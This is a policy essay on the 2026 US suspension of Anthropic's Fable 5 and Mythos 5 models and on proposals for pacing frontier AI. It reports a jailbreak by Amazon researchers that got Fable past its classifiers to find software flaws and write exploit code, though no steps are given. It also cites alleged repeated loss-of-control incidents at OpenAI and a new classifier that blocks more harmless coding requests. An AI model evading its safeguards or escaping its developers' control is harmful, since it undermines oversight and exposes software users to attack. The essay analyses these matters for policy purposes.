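On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to trusted defenders in Project Glasswing. It released a public version, Fable 5, the same day with added safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Stimson Center reports that Amazon alerted the White House on June 12. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. A source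 familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration also stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public.

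Officials have said much less about the episode than Anthropic has. On June 26, they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. They lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the decision by saying Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them. Lutnick later said his department had spent two weeks working with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. He did not explain what Fable could do that other models could not.

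The ban did produce some results. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised government testers earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power to help them. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of existing cooperation, so the ban was only partly responsible for these results.

The ban did little to protect against hackers if Anthropic's tests are right. Every model the company tried could reproduce Fable's demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, and the government may have known something it did not share. But CAISI, the government's testing center, could have given other models the same task before the order went out.

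The drawbacks are easier to see. The public lost Fable, American defenders went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Stimson Center expects some countries to choose Chinese AI now that Washington has shown it can cut them off overnight.

The episode fails most of the five tests. The signal was a report from one company, apparently without a comparison to what other models could do. CAISI had relevant expertise but no settled role in the decision. The authority came from export law, which concerns foreigners, and the order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. The order had no end date, and the restriction ended when the two sides reached a deal. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through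 a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

Since then, Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. Its draft has four criteria:

1. how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools
2. how many kinds of attack it works for
3. how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
4. how easily other people could find it

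Based on Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on at least the first. A high score could trigger restrictions, but the government should set the threshold, because developers would benefit from a lenient one.

### A crackdown or no choice

In their July article for Lawfare, Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a government caught unprepared by the next dangerous model will either overreact or find that nothing it can do will help. It may overreact because a crackdown is the only response available. They note that Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, had already suggested making developers prove that models are safe before release, as drugmakers must. In other cases it may be too late to act, because nobody can take back a published open model or chips already shipped to another country, and a stockpile of protective equipment has to be started before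 an epidemic.

They consider Mythos a relatively easy case, since the owners of important software might have needed only a few weeks' head start. Project Glasswing's results suggest this was too optimistic for open-source software, where most reported flaws were still unfixed in November.

Arbitrary restriction also discourages honesty. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that if a developer found a dangerous biological ability in its next model, its executives might hesitate to tell an administration with a record of improvised decisions. Officials would then have less time to prepare. Published rules would make it safer for companies to come forward.

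Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in their Knight Institute essay, warning that governments that neglect resilience will end up with harsher and less effective measures. But they also fear that each new technology would add to the government's emergency powers, while Leicht and Phillips-Robins want officials to prepare narrow interventions now. Giving those interventions an automatic end date would partly address Narayanan and Kapoor's concern, provided that governments had to publish their reasons for any renewal.

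### Three possible signals

| Signal | Evidence from 2026 | Possible false alarm | Possible failure to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump in attack ability | OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network the first time AISI used it | Older models may already be able to do the same damage | Every model fails the test until one suddenly passes |
| A sustained speed-up of AI research by AI | Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80 percent of its code | More code may not mean faster research | Companies measure themselves, and the speed-up may be abrupt |
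| Repeated loss of control | California alleges more than 80 cases at OpenAI | The company that searches hardest reports the most cases | The first serious case may be irreversible |

Even a good test can produce many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose evaluators test 20 models a year, of which two are dangerous. The test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. On average it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, so if the government restricts every flagged model, half of its restrictions are mistakes. If it acts only when a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the model, 90 percent of its restrictions are justified, but it misses 19 percent of dangerous models instead of 10. A sensible compromise is to allow a delay of a few weeks after one positive test and require a second positive test for any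 longer restriction.

Better measurements would also help. Every few months, outside evaluators could time the same set of research projects with and without AI to detect whether it is speeding up research. A failure that recurs after the company claims to have fixed it is more informative about loss of control than the total number of failures. California alleges that this happened at OpenAI in September.

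Officials should choose these measures before an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that whoever moved first on AGI would gain an advantage wanted aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's usual processes.

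### Slowing the frontier together

A coordinated slowdown is an alternative both to racing and to relying on resilience alone. Frontier developers would continue building more capable models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists his three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards, and international coordination on the rate of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

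A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but an agreement among rivals to slow down together may be illegal. By September 21, AI users in Florida and California had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition, as Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports. Antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that existing guidance covers sharing technical information about cyber threats and does not settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development or release dates. A law that imposed the same limits on every frontier developer would remove the need for a private agreement.

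The endorsements did not stop new releases. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if security and safety had not improved enough by January. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

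In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence. Six weeks is a short delay, though Amodei considers it substantial in a field where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei's second essay also proposes legislation. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent auditors inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, which would give people time to study the new model first. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research.

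OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). These limits would require an agreed measure of intelligence well above the human level, which is harder to define than a waiting period.

Critics attack these proposals from both sides. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and startups cannot. His objection is partly convincing for audits of every small custom model, but much less so for a waiting period that applies only to frontier companies. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is too little and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects even a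 pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). By early December, eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had enacted none of these proposals.

### What limits on frontier training would require

Toner's main objection to nonproliferation is that any fixed ability gets cheaper to reproduce. This objection doesn't apply to limits on frontier training, because they move up with the frontier and so always apply to the few organizations able to train the most capable models. The limits also give defenders more time before the next dangerous ability appears.

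But they do not stop an existing ability from spreading, and rivals can catch up while the leaders wait. Suppose an American company produces a new generation of models every six months, and a 90-day wait makes that nine months. If Chinese developers still take six months, they gain three months with each American generation. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. A six-month lead would disappear after two American generations, or 18 months. The loss would be smaller if the company did other useful work while it waited, or if Chinese progress depended on copying American models. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft to preserve the lead.

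An agreement with China would need verification. Counting chips would not be enough, because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Inspectors would also need to know how companies were using them. A waiting period would be even harder to check, because a company could break it by using a model internally, with no visible sign outside. Evaluators inside American companies could examine the companies' records, but neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors that access.

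Verification would also have to extend to other countries. On November 16, the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centers. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licenses, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

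*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify an attack on its AI projects, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The paper is responding to the deterrence strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, but its argument also applies to a treaty that relies on spying instead of inspections, since neither side can enforce a limit it cannot measure. A RAND model of the race suggests that countries will keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks, which means each side understands the danger and knows that the other does too.

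### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China took a small step in that direction in September by agreeing to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

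At their summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump opposed global regulation, and the two leaders did not agree to any limits on training. Shared testing methods would still be useful, because two countries cannot agree on a limit to what AI may do if they measure its abilities differently. Through the warning channel, each government could also learn about a loss of control that its own companies had not yet experienced.

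### Combining the approaches

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) identifies two prerequisites for benefiting from AI. People need a way to live with AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and the world needs a security system stable enough for people to build that way of living. Each prerequisite depends on the other. Resilience contributes mainly to the first, because if a hospital can work without AI, its managers can switch the AI off. International limits contribute mainly to the second.

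Governments could combine the approaches by continuing resilience work all the time and setting a separate trigger for each restriction. They would delay a new model's release, perhaps for 60 days, if tests showed that it gave attackers a serious ability they could not get elsewhere. Vetted defenders would have access throughout the delay. Governments would limit frontier training if there was evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, or that companies kept losing control of their systems after claiming to have fixed the problem. Congress would need to create the legal authority for these restrictions beforehand, and a limit meant to last for years would need China's participation.

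These measures can interfere with each other. The June order took Mythos 5 away from people using it to protect infrastructure, which a written exemption for defenders could have prevented. Chip controls may preserve enough of an American lead to make a domestic slowdown feasible, but they also antagonize China, whose cooperation a lasting limit requires. It threatened countermeasures after the November rule. Washington might eventually have to offer China access to some chips in return for inspections.

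Delays can also draw money and attention away from defense, as the Stimson Center warns. A law could counter this by requiring the government to publish a funded repair plan whenever it delays a model. If the model endangered hospital software, for example, the plan would list the systems to fix or disconnect and who would pay. Without such a plan, the hospitals could be just as vulnerable when the 60-day delay ended.
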